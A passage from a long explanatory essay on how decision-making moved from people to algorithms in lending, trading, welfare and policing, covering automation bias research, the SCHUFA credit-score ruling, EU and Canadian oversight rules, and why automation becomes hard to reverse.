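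When Alon-Barkat and Busuioc repeated the experiment with Dutch civil servants, this selective pattern did not appear. The civil servants took part shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, which the researchers suggest had made them more alert to discrimination. If so, resistance to the pattern may depend on how recently something went wrong.

Judges can use a score selectively too. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) draws on interviews with judges in four large US criminal courts. The judges, under pressure from heavy caseloads and public scrutiny, cited risk scores in some pretrial hearings to justify punitive decisions. The judge still makes the decision in these hearings, but the score makes it look more objective than it is. A defendant who challenges the score may therefore be disputing something that didn't determine the outcome.

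These averages also hide large differences between people. *Man and machine* reports that a minority of judges made better decisions than the algorithm recommended. An agency with a single policy for all judges would either lose that minority's contribution by removing discretion or keep the other judges' mistakes by protecting it.

### What could reconcile the results

Allegheny's staff had heard the call, and they could look up the correct information about a family in the county's records even when the model had received a zero instead. They had also learned the job before the score existed. A London officer with a camera image and a photograph had little else to check the match against. De-Arteaga and colleagues identify the Allegheny staff's access to this information and their experience as likely reasons for their success, but couldn't test either one separately. They also ask whether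 staff hired after the tool was introduced would do as well.

The kind of task may also matter. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, most studies of automation bias concern questions a person could answer by looking, such as whether a machine has a fault. Studies of algorithm aversion mostly concern forecasts of what someone will do, where even a perfect reviewer will often be wrong. A person may find it easier to reject a forecast about a family than an alarm in a cockpit. Other studies have found that people rely more on the machine when tasks are complex or time is short, which could explain part of the difference between a courtroom and a cockpit.

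Explaining scores to reviewers has uncertain effects. Allegheny's staff, like the Dutch tax officials, received scores without reasons, but Allegheny's staff could look up the facts themselves. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that a list of the model's inputs might have exposed the fault, or might have reassured staff and discouraged them from opening the records.

Some of the disagreement also comes from measuring different things. The Allegheny study measured whether staff noticed faulty scores, while much of the research Green cites measured whether people's changes improved on the algorithm overall. A reviewer can notice faulty scores without improving the overall results, like the loan officers who caught five errors but made 15 correct outputs wrong.

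Software can also help reviewers check cases. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for reviewing debt cases in which the person sued hasn't responded and the court may rule for the creditor without a contest. Reviewers have to confirm facts such as the debtor's address and the date of the last payment. The assistant cited documents in the file. With its help, reviewers were 5.3 percentage points more accurate (implying a rise from about 88% to 94%) and spent over 25% less time on each requirement. Errors about the balance of the debt fell by 62%. The software gave reviewers time and information, which they often lack. However, a reviewer who comes to rely on its citations may stop looking for documents that it missed.

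Field evidence is still scarce. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), which studies developers supervising AI agents, notes that most research on oversight is either theoretical or based on artificial checking tasks. This makes the Allegheny and Kentucky studies especially valuable, because the people in them were making real decisions and had careers to protect.

### What the policies ask for

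Of the 41 documents Green reviewed, 20 restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise human discretion and seven ask for "meaningful" human involvement. An agency can often avoid the restrictions on "solely" automated decisions by adding someone who approves everything. The documents that emphasise discretion protect a right to override that judges and social workers usually already have. None of the seven defines "meaningful" involvement precisely, although they suggest that reviewers should be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand it and consider all the relevant information.

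Green's larger objection is that having a nominal reviewer leads people to accept a bad system. Courts in Indiana and Wisconsin allowed risk scores in criminal sentencing partly because judges remained free to decide how much weight to give them. If judges can't tell when a score is wrong, that freedom is a poor reason to allow the scores.

Green would keep the reviewers, but he proposes that agencies justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable for a decision and give evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would have to review and approve the justification before the agency uses the system. Green acknowledges the Allegheny result, which counts against a blanket claim that people cannot catch errors. But the result supports his demand for evidence, because it depended on local conditions that another agency might not have.

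### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

The best-known rule on solely automated decisions is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions if the decision is necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. When an organisation relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

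The word "solely" seemed to exclude credit bureaus from the rule, because they supply scores and lenders decide. The EU's top court (CJEU) examined that argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from the German credit bureau SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held about her and to delete entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions.

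The German court that referred the case saw that SCHUFA's argument could leave OQ without an explanation from either company. SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the decision because, on its account, it hadn't made one, and the lender couldn't explain the score because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

On 7 December 2023, the EU court ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract, according to the law firm Michalsons. The court relied on the German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases", according to the constitutional law website Verfassungsblog (2023). It therefore gave more weight to what determined the outcome in practice than to who formally refused the loan.

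The judgment's evidence has the same weakness as a low override rate, since a careful officer who read the files might have refused most of the same people. The judgment also leaves open how much influence counts as strong. A lender that refuses 98% of low-scoring applicants is probably covered, but one that refuses 70% after a real review may not be.

The court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it, according to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*. This partly answers Green's complaint that a right to human review after the fact has to be invoked by the people harmed, many of whom lack the knowledge or money to do so. The court sent the case back to the court in Wiesbaden to decide whether an exception in German law covered SCHUFA's scoring, so the ruling didn't itself outlaw credit scores. The Wiesbaden court had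 already expressed serious doubts about whether the German provision was compatible with Article 22.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions made without people, while Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems. It requires providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. It also names automation bias as something these people should be aware of. A separate article requires organisations that use such a system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

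On paper, these rules address most of what a reviewer needs. But they set no minimum time per case, so a bank could train its officers well, give them a working stop button, and still assign them 300 files a day. Reviewers who know about automation bias can also still be influenced by it.

The rules also don't apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but nine days earlier the EU published an amendment that delayed them (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). They will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for credit assessment, from 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review, and to AI built into products covered by EU safety law from 2 August 2028, according to the law firm VdA.

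### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the operator protects the system's reputation and the organisations behind it.

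The loan officer with 96 seconds per file could end up in this position. If one of her refusals turns out to be unlawful, the bank can point to her signature and to a policy that allowed her to overrule the software. Nothing in the customer's file records how long she had to read it. Vendors can use the same defence. Northpointe, which developed the COMPAS score to predict whether defendants will be arrested again, acknowledges that the score can be wrong and says staff should override it "as appropriate". This makes staff responsible for finding errors in a product they did not design.

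Relieving reviewers of all responsibility wouldn't solve this. *Computer Says No* (2021) cites evidence that people who expect to answer for their decisions examine them more thoroughly and are less prone to automation bias. Accountability helps if the officer has a payslip to consult and ten minutes to read it. Otherwise, the threat of blame can make her more anxious but no better informed, and she may protect herself by following the software's recommendation.

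If Albright is right, Kentucky's judges had the opposite experience from Elish's operators. The recommendation shielded judges who followed it from blame, because the legislature had publicly endorsed it. A bank's customer, by contrast, usually doesn't know who chose the cut-off and can blame only the officer.

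## Whether anyone chose to hand over control

Somebody chose every cut-off and default in these histories, but that doesn't show that anyone chose to take decisions away from people. The table below lists the main recorded decisions in all five cases, and whether anyone raised the loss of human judgement with the people who made them.

| Case | Recorded decision | Who took it | Stated purpose | Did anyone put the loss of human judgement to them? |
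|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | Asking mortgage lenders to use credit scores (1995) | Freddie Mac, a buyer of loans | More consistent and reliable reviews | Not on record; Freddie Mac asked for closer human review of low scores |
| Share trading | Protecting only quotes that execute automatically (2005) | The SEC | Better prices for investors | Partly; the SEC openly discussed how slowly people responded |
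| Share trading | Giving up the auction for electronic orders (2006) | New York Stock Exchange managers, with the SEC's approval | Handling more orders, faster | Yes; the managers considered a bigger trading floor instead |
| Pricing | Turning on auto-accept for rents | Landlords, coached by RealPage | Revenue growth | Some landlords set their limits knowingly; RealPage planned to widen them |
| Content ranking | Ranking the news feed (2009) | Facebook | Showing users what they want to see | Not on record; no employee had chosen each user's posts before |
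| Welfare | Approving Robodebt (2015) | A committee of the Australian Cabinet | Saving money | Yes, about using fewer staff; no, about how software would calculate debts |

### What the people in charge thought they were deciding

Facebook's managers had too many posts and needed a way to order them. There is no mention of authority in the public record of the decision to rank posts, perhaps because nobody inside the company stood to lose any. The Dutch tax authority likewise acquired a tool for choosing which benefit applications its staff would review. Both organisations adopted a tool to solve a practical problem without mentioning who would make the decisions.

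Freddie Mac made the decisive choice in mortgage lending, but the loan decisions belonged to the lenders. Kiviat calls the choice momentous and points out that Freddie Mac had other ways to make its reviews more consistent, so it acted deliberately. The vendor apparently did not arrange it, since the 1995 letter surprised even Fair Isaac, which sold the scores. But explicit delegation requires someone who is entitled to make a decision to hand it over, and Freddie Mac was entitled to decide only which loans to buy.

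The SEC could decide which prices the law protected, but it didn't trade shares. Its decision is unusually well documented. The SEC heard more than 30 panellists in April 2004, received over 700 letters on its first proposal and more than 1,500 on its second, and replied to a dissent in the final text. It gave two main reasons for the rule. Small investors would trust the market more if they were sure of the best price, and trading would cost less. It cited estimates that trading cost between $30 billion and more than $100 billion a year. Neither reason concerns who should judge a trade, although the SEC foresaw that the rule would lead to more automated trading.

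RealPage also influenced decisions that belonged to somebody else, by training advisors to talk landlords into wider limits on auto-accept.

The Cabinet committee was badly informed about Robodebt, but it did consent to automation, so the claim that nobody decided is false in that case. The New York Stock Exchange's managers and American Airlines also knew that they were ending case-by-case decisions.

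Even an explicit decision to hand over control may not shift it. Kentucky's legislature ordered judges to consider risk scores, but the judges mostly went back to how they had decided cases before.

The table covers only decisions that left a public record. Thousands of lenders adopted credit scores, and some of their boards may have voted to stop reading applicants' files and recorded the vote in minutes that no historian has seen.

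### Theories of how control moves

In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the political theorist Langdon Winner described "technological drift," in which people adopt many technologies, each for narrow reasons, and the technologies then interact in ways that no person or institution anticipated. Winner thought that people, rather than machines with a will of their own, made each change but lost control of the combined result.

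Mortgage lending fits this description well. Freddie Mac wanted a measure of credit history that brokers couldn't alter. Fannie Mae didn't want the loans that Freddie Mac rejected, programmers needed thresholds to write into their software, and investors wanted a common standard. None of them had to intend that loan officers stop judging borrowers. Winner also described "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their goals to suit the tools they have. Freddie Mac meant a score of 660 as a minimum that a borrower's other strengths could offset, but lenders and investors came to treat it as the definition of a prime borrower.

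Winner's theory explains less when one body could foresee most of the consequences and went ahead, as the SEC did. It is also easy to apply too widely, because almost any history contains side effects that somebody failed to predict. A historian who claims drift needs evidence that the people involved didn't anticipate the transfer, and that evidence is often missing.

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is responsible for the outcome. He rejected blaming whoever is at the top, because that person may have known and done little, and blaming the organisation as a whole, because then no individual is held responsible. He proposed judging each official by what they contributed and whether ignorance or compulsion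 excused it.

The problem of many hands helps explain why officials kept using Robodebt's averages until November 2019, although they had first heard in 2014 that the method might be unlawful. The tribunal, the Ombudsman and the outside lawyers each saw part of the problem, and those with the power to stop the scheme could point to someone else's assurance. Thompson's theory doesn't predict when a decision will move to software, though, because the same problem arises in governments without computers.

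In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), Dutch public administration scholars Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis used the Dutch agencies that handled student grants and traffic fines to examine where officials' discretion goes when an agency automates. In a street-level bureaucracy, an official meets the citizen and judges the case. In a screen-level bureaucracy, the official enters facts into a form, and the software limits the possible decisions. A system-level bureaucracy handles routine cases automatically, and its staff mostly build the system, answer questions or deal with complaints. For example, after a traffic camera photographs a speeding car, a computer identifies the owner and issues the fine.

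Bovens and Zouridis argued that discretion passes to the designers and lawyers who turn the law into software. Robodebt shows how much power this can give them. The designers' choice to average incomes affected hundreds of thousands of cases, whereas a caseworker who misread the law in the same way would have harmed only the people in her own files.

Later research supports the general point. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, a study of Canada's register of government AI, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) conclude from a review of earlier work that public-sector algorithms often redistribute discretion instead of removing it. One system in the register highlights "essential details" for officers who assess employers' requests to hire foreign workers. The officers still decide, but whoever configured the system has influenced which facts they notice.

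The 2002 account fits fixed rules better than models that learn from past cases. A programmer who writes "divide by 26" has made a choice that another person can find and question. In Rotterdam, nobody had to write a rule treating a claimant's poor command of Dutch as suspicious, because the model learned that pattern from old investigations. The designers chose the data and the method, but they may not have known what the model would learn.

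### Did control pass to other people instead?

If discretion moves to designers, it may be misleading to say that decisions moved to algorithms. Perhaps control simply passed from some people to others. This is largely true of policy. Freddie Mac's staff chose the credit score threshold of 620, and engineers at X choose how much a reply counts in ranking posts. A scorecard's points can be added up by hand, so whoever sets the points and the cut-off can work out in advance how it will treat any applicant.

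Choosing an outcome in advance becomes harder as software grows more complex or begins to interact with other software. Two booksellers' pricing programs reacted to each other until a textbook about flies was listed at $23 million, a price neither seller chose. In experiments by Calvano and colleagues, pricing programs learned to punish a competitor's price cuts, although nobody had programmed them to. Nobody chose these outcomes, though the programs' owners could still have switched them off.

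A caseworker judges individual cases, but even a designer who understands the software perfectly decides only how to treat everyone who scores 619. The designer doesn't learn that one of them missed three payments while in hospital, and if no officer reads the file, nobody does. The objection is right about who makes the rules, but a rule made in advance can't replace a person who can notice where it doesn't fit.

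### Is adopting a tool the same as choosing its effects?

Anyone who foresees an effect and goes ahead has accepted that effect, even if it wasn't their aim. A landlord who lets software raise rents by up to 3% a day without review can foresee such increases, and has therefore accepted them. The SEC likewise chose more automated trading when it adopted a rule that it expected to have that effect.

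Outcomes are much harder to foresee near the beginning of a long chain of decisions. What happened to loan officers after Freddie Mac's 1995 letter depended on how Fannie Mae, software developers, rating agencies and lenders acted over the next eight years. Similarly, a manager who asks officers to write down a reason when they depart from a score might guess that they will depart from it less often, but she cannot know that someone else will later add an automatic deadline.

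Some people also fail to consider effects they could have foreseen. Criminal law often distinguishes recklessness, or knowingly taking an unjustified risk, from negligence, or failing to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed. Both can deserve blame, but only the reckless person has made a choice about the risk. The difference also affects how to prevent a repeat. A compulsory question about the loss of human judgement could help a manager who hadn't considered it, but it would do little to stop one who already knew and didn't mind, unless somebody else read the answer.

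### Is "nobody decided" just an excuse?

A bank can say that the buyers of its loans insisted on scores. Those buyers can say that they only asked for information, and the supplier can say that its customers make the decisions, as both SCHUFA and RealPage did. The explanation that control shifted gradually without anyone choosing it could give all of them a respectable way to avoid blame.

Thompson's approach prevents this, because small decisions are still decisions, and investigators can ask what each person knew and could have done. They did so after Robodebt and found serious corrupt conduct by two officials, without having to show that anyone had planned the whole disaster.

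The excuse that nobody chose to hand over control is easier to maintain when nobody has searched the files. Some of the clearest evidence of intent in the five cases comes from Robodebt, where a public inquiry could compel testimony, and from RealPage, where government lawyers obtained internal documents for a lawsuit. Much of the evidence on Facebook's ranking weights came from a former employee. The history of mortgage scoring relies more on published letters and voluntary interviews. Searching a large lender's files might turn up executives discussing the end of the loan officer's judgement. The five cases therefore probably look more like drift than they were, although nobody can say by how much.

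### What explicit delegation looks like on paper

Canada's federal government has rules that come close to requiring explicit delegation. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* took effect in 2019 and binds most federal departments. (The Treasury Board is a committee of ministers that oversees government administration.)

Under the version amended in 2023, a senior official, normally the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, is responsible for each system. Before using the system on real cases, that official must complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that places the system at one of four levels. The level depends on the likely effects on the people concerned:

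| Level | Likely effect of a decision | May software decide alone? | Who must approve the system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, brief and reversible | Yes | No special approval |
| II | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | Yes | No special approval |
| III | High, lasting and hard to reverse | No, a person must make the final decision | The head of the department |
| IV | Very high, permanent | No, a person must make the final decision | The Treasury Board |

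The official must also consult the department's lawyers from the concept stage, tell people that software will play a part in the decision, and update the assessment when the system's function or scope changes. The questionnaire now covers the reasons for automating, a change the Government of Canada announced in *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023).

A department can't avoid these duties by having someone sign every decision. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers systems that only show an officer a score, a summary or a recommendation. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a legal study, adds that the directive may also cover AI agents that delegate tasks or carry out transactions.

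At level II or above, a department must have at least one outside expert review the system and must publish the findings before launch. Under similar rules, a competent reviewer could have recognised the problem with Robodebt's averaging before the first letters went out. If Robodebt had been rated level III, a person would have had to make each final decision, which would have used up much of the expected savings.

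But the department completes the assessment that sets the level. If Robodebt had been rated level II, the software could have decided alone without special approval. The duty to consult lawyers might not have helped either, since government lawyers warned about averaging in 2014 and the scheme still went ahead.

The directive also has gaps. It doesn't apply to the Canada Revenue Agency, the country's tax authority, or to systems from before April 2020 that departments haven't significantly changed. It excludes software that only automates calculations or applies straightforward legal criteria. A department could have tried to describe Robodebt's averaging as a calculation, although the averages replaced an officer's enquiries into what someone had earned.

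Authority can also shift to a system without any change to the software. Under the guide, extending a system to a new group of clients is a significant modification and requires an updated assessment. A manager's demand for faster decisions doesn't appear to count as one, because the system stays the same. Yet officers with less time per case may accept more of the system's recommendations.

### Whether departments follow the rules

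Canadian departments were slow to comply. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cites an early Globe and Mail report that departments had submitted only one assessment, from the Treasury Board itself. The newspaper also found that the defence department had failed to carry one out. The Conversation's *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians* counted 18 published assessments, and the World Privacy Forum (2024) later counted 22. Scassa's *Canada's proposed AI Register* notes that the assessments are supposed to be publicly available on the government's data portal, "and some are."

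Calculating a compliance rate from these counts would require knowing how many systems need an assessment. The government has since published a list of its AI systems (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government*, 2025). Das and colleagues analysed all 409 entries and found that about 21% of the systems, or roughly 88, use personal information. That is four times the number of assessments in the 2024 count, but some of the 88 may still have been in development, belonged to exempt agencies or played no part in decisions about individuals. Departments may also have published more assessments since that count. The deadline for existing systems to comply was 24 June 2026, according to *SCITUS* (2026), a proposed framework for managing AI risk in Canada.

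The register is a poor record of who decides. Das and colleagues found that its entries describe what systems can do but include little about how staff learn to use them or how much discretion staff keep. It covers only 42 of the more than 200 organisations in the federal government. The researchers examined the entries and didn't observe anyone at work, so officers may have more discretion than the register suggests.

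The Netherlands also introduced a public register of government algorithms after the childcare benefits scandal, according to DutchNews' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024). The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) reported that six of the nine organisations it examined didn't know which employees had access to the algorithm and its data. The system that decides whether drivers are medically fit met every basic requirement, so automated decisions can be well controlled.

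Two years later the auditors asked 70 government organisations about AI. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) counted 433 systems and found only 5%, or about 22, in the register. Many of the 433 were experiments, but even if all 22 registered systems were among the 120 in regular use, agencies had registered fewer than one in five of those 120. For more than half of the 433 systems, the organisations hadn't weighed the opportunities against the risks.

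The auditors also saw an incentive for organisations to classify their systems as low risk. Canadian officials have a similar incentive, because rating a system III instead of II means paying people to make the final decisions.

The Dutch parliament asked each ministry for a plan to register algorithms with a substantial impact, in addition to high-risk AI, according to the Ministerie van Algemene Zaken's *Informatie- en communicatietechnologie (ICT)* (2025), a letter from the prime minister's department. That department had one algorithm in the register, though it may not use many. In August 2025 the cabinet acknowledged that progress on registration was still insufficient and that high-risk systems therefore lacked adequate oversight, according to Privacy-Web's *Kamerbrief met kabinetsreactie op rapportage AI- en algoritmerisico's Nederland* (2025).

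## Why decisions became hard to take back

American law lets a bank tell its loan officers to stop using credit scores and go back to reading every file. But investors would still expect a score on each loan, many officers would never have worked without one, competitors would approve loans faster, and the bank might have too many applications to read. These obstacles can build up even if nobody wants the switch to scores to be permanent.

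### Other systems come to depend on the output

Once most mortgages had a credit score, programmers could write it into underwriting software, investors could use it to compare bundles of mortgages, and Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could use it to set prices. Each found it easier to use an existing number than to produce a new one. A lender that wants to drop the score now has to satisfy all of these users, and a program that requires a number between 300 and 850 can't use a loan officer's written opinion of a borrower.

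Stock trading has a similar shared number, the national best bid and offer, which combines the best displayed prices across all US exchanges. SIFMA's *The Trade-Through Rule and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS* (2026), a letter to the SEC, lists some of what depends on it: the prices brokers show customers, statistics on how well they carry out orders, several order types, restrictions on short selling, and controls on sudden price moves. Rule 611, which protects automated quotes, helps ensure that traders can get the displayed prices. SIFMA calls the rule the "head of an octopus" because changing it can affect so many other parts of the market.

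### The people who did the work leave or lose skill

A bank that stops training officers to judge applications may notice no difference for years, because its older staff still know how. When they retire, nobody is left to teach their successors. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation takes away the routine work that kept people in practice and leaves them with the cases it can't handle, which are often the hardest.

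Some of the most direct recent evidence comes from medicine. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced AI that highlights possible growths. In the three months before the introduction, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). In the three months afterwards, the figure was 145 of 648 (22.4%). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

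The doctors may have become less skilled or less watchful, but the researchers hadn't randomly assigned patients to the earlier and later periods. The centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, up from 795 in the first, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. Even with the AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it before. Either the AI didn't make up for the lost skill, or something else had changed, such as the patients or the workload. Three months is also too short to show whether the decline lasts, or how quickly doctors would recover if they stopped using AI.

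Some skills seem to survive a lack of practice better than others. In a 2014 study, Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with much of the automation switched off. The pilots could still handle the controls and scan the instruments fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of where the aircraft was, working out the next navigation step and recognising a failed instrument, which are the skills a pilot needs most when the automation stops working.

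Findings about doctors and pilots apply to loan officers only by analogy. The main histories of credit scoring describe how officers' work changed, but they don't test how well officers can still judge an application without a score.

### Whoever goes back alone loses

If only one lender returns to manual review, it has higher costs than its competitors. It may also attract their rejected applicants, much as Fannie Mae stood to receive the loans that Freddie Mac turned away in 1995. It also loses any benefit it got from using the same method as other lenders.

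The economist W. Brian Arthur's model of that last effect became widely known when he published it in 1989. An earlier version, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), introduces the idea with an island where cars have just arrived and people may drive on either side of the road. Once enough drivers happen to choose the left, everyone else does too, even though neither side is better.

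In the model, users arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between two technologies. Half naturally prefer one and half prefer the other, but each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, which economists call increasing returns.

Suppose the users are lenders choosing between manual review and credit scores. One lender prefers manual review, which would be worth $100 per loan to it if no other lender used either method. Scores would be worth $60. Every lender already using a method adds $5 to its value, because more users attract more software suppliers, trained staff and investors who understand it. The lender chooses scores if

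$$60 + 5n_{\text{scores}} > 100 + 5n_{\text{manual}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad n_{\text{scores}} - n_{\text{manual}} > 8$$

where each *n* is the number of lenders already using that method.

| Lenders using manual review | Lenders using scores | Value of manual review | Value of scores | The lender's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | $115 | $75 | Manual review |
| 3 | 11 | $115 | $115 | Either |
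| 3 | 12 | $115 | $120 | Scores |

In the last row, the lender adopts scores although its own preference hasn't changed. If the other 15 lenders had all chosen manual review, that method would be worth $175 to it. From this point on, lenders with either preference choose scores, so the lead of scores can only grow.

Small subsidies stop working as the lead grows. When scores are nine lenders ahead, a subsidy of just over $5 per loan would persuade this lender to choose manual review. When they are 100 ahead, it would take more than $460. Arthur adds that a subsidy large enough to revive the losing technology could drive out the winner.

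Chance affects which method wins. If the lenders who prefer scores feel just as strongly as those who prefer manual review, each method wins half the time. If they feel twice as strongly, they choose manual review only once it leads by 17, while the other lenders choose scores once scores lead by nine. Scores then win 17 times out of 26, or about 65% of the time. Manual review wins the rest, so the outcome alone doesn't show which method lenders valued more at the start.

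The model simplifies the market by assuming that lenders choose once, can't wait and can't act together. Chance also mattered less in the mortgage market than in the model, because two very large buyers asked for scores within months of each other. Arthur notes that both technologies can survive if additional users eventually stop adding benefit, which may be why some small lenders still rely on interviews.

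Competition is harsher in share trading. A market maker who went back to changing quotes by hand would lose money, even if using the same technology as everyone else had no other benefit.

### The volume and pace outgrow people

Automation can increase the number of decisions as well as change who makes them. A hypothetical bank with 20 officers who each spend half an hour on an application can handle 320 applications in an eight-hour day. Software makes each decision cheaper, so the bank begins to offer small loans that weren't worth an officer's time before. If it grows to 6,400 applications a day, returning to manual review would require 400 officers. Otherwise the bank would have to turn away most of its new customers, who may be glad of the loans.

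Hiring more people can help with the volume of decisions but not with their speed. The SEC's *The Trade-Through Rule and Locked and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS* (2026), its proposal to repeal Rule 611, describes the old system linking exchanges, under which a market receiving an order generally had up to 30 seconds to respond. That is three million times as long as the 10 microseconds that can now separate the first firm in a race to trade from the second. People could decide on individual trades again only if the whole market slowed down, which no single firm can arrange.

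### Collingridge's dilemma

These obstacles all tend to grow while people are still learning what effects a system has. David Collingridge described this dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much else depends on it that changing it has become slow and expensive.

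In 1995 Freddie Mac could have changed its credit score thresholds by sending lenders another letter. It had little reason to, because nobody had yet seen 620 and 660 become fixed cutoffs. By the time data on millions of loans showed that they had, the cutoffs were also built into the software.

Collingridge doubted that better forecasting could solve the problem. He advised decision-makers to expect mistakes and favour choices that are easy to correct. Amsterdam made such a choice when it tested its welfare model before relying on it.

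The dilemma explains Robodebt less well, because officials had legal warnings before the scheme began, when stopping it would have cost almost nothing.

### Replacing Classic FICO

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac required Classic FICO scores for nearly 30 years. Their joint guide for the mortgage industry, *Enterprise Credit Score Models and Credit Reports Initiative* (2026), covers most of the history of the attempt to replace those scores. Fannie Mae's letter to lenders, *VantageScore 4.0 Broad Lender Availability* (2026), covers the last step.

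| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2014 | The two companies and their regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), begin work on new requirements |
| 2018 | The Credit Score Competition Act requires FHFA to set up a process for validating other scores |
| 2022 | FHFA announces the validation of two scores, VantageScore 4.0 and FICO Score 10T |
| July 2025 | FHFA approves letting lenders choose between VantageScore 4.0 and Classic FICO |
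| April 2026 | A limited group of lenders may begin using VantageScore 4.0 |
| September 2026 | All lenders that sell loans to Fannie Mae may use it |

Much of the work was on the systems around the score. The two companies published VantageScore 4.0 scores for a decade of past loans, covering tens of millions of mortgages, so that lenders and investors could study them. They and FICO didn't agree on terms for publishing similar data about FICO Score 10T until December 2025. Software suppliers had to update their products, and the two companies had to adapt their own underwriting and delivery systems and set separate prices for loans with the new score.

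FHFA tried to limit the disruption by changing as little else as possible. Lenders still order scores from three credit bureaus, take each borrower's middle score, and use the lowest middle score for the loan. If a couple's middle scores are 700 and 655, for example, the lender uses 655.

Classic FICO has not been fully replaced. Lenders may still use it, and in September 2026 they couldn't yet use FICO Score 10T for loans they sold to Fannie Mae. Lenders can choose between scores only for loans that go through the automated system, because manually underwritten loans must use Classic FICO.

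None of this returned decisions to loan officers. FHFA's *Homebuying Advances into New Era of Credit Score Competition* (2026) lists the benefits as lower costs, more competition and credit for paying rent. Even replacing one score with another took eight years from the act of Congress and 12 from the start of the work. Contract negotiations and testing account for some of that time, so the delay doesn't reflect technical difficulty alone. But replacing scores with officers' judgement would probably be harder, because lenders would have to hire and train people, and investors would need a new way to compare loans.

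### The proposal to repeal Rule 611

In June 2026 the SEC proposed to repeal Rule 611, which had put manual quotes at a legal disadvantage. The commissioners had adopted the rule in 2005 by three votes to two, according to WilmerHale's *The SEC Takes Aim at the Trade-Through Rule* (2026). Paul Atkins, one of the two dissenters, is now the SEC's chairman.

The SEC argues the rule has become costly. Because every exchange's best automated quote has legal protection, brokers in practice have to connect to every exchange, directly or through another firm, even if little trading happens there. The number of exchanges trading these shares has grown from eight to 17, and the SEC has approved three more. The SEC also believes the rule contributed to the race for speed.

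Another of its reasons is that the market is already automated. Links between exchanges were slow in 2005, but fast connections are now widely available. The SEC accepts that Regulation NMS pushed markets towards automation, although it says this might have happened anyway. Jane Street, a trading firm that supports repeal, compared the rule to training wheels.

Repealing Rule 611 would end the legal distinction between automated and manual quotes, since neither would have protection. It could also give brokers more freedom in handling large orders. Some large investors complained that the rule makes brokers deal with small quotes on many exchanges instead of using their own judgement about where to trade. But brokers now exercise that judgement mostly through software, and repeal alone wouldn't bring back the old network of specialists and floor brokers.

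The rule doesn't cover very small orders or trading outside normal hours, so these trades provide some evidence of how markets behave without it. SEC staff found that at most 2.4% of them were made at a worse price than another exchange was displaying. The SEC calls this relatively low, but it is close to the 2.5% that the SEC considered a problem in 2005, although the two figures cover different kinds of trades. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, wants to keep the rule and says repeal could hurt small investors, according to Finance Magnates' *The SEC Wants to Scrap a 20-Year Stock Rule* (2026).

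The SEC received more than 1,200 comment letters and hasn't made a final decision yet. In October its director of trading and markets, Jamie Selway, said a decision would probably come in the first quarter of 2027, according to an investment newsletter article, *The SEC Wants to Drop the Rule Behind 17 Stock Exchanges* (Gayed, 2026). He also said staff would recommend changes to exchange fees and minimum price steps at the same time. SIFMA's octopus fairly describes the difficulty, since even the rule's opponents don't expect to remove it on its own.

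### What happened when the trading floor closed

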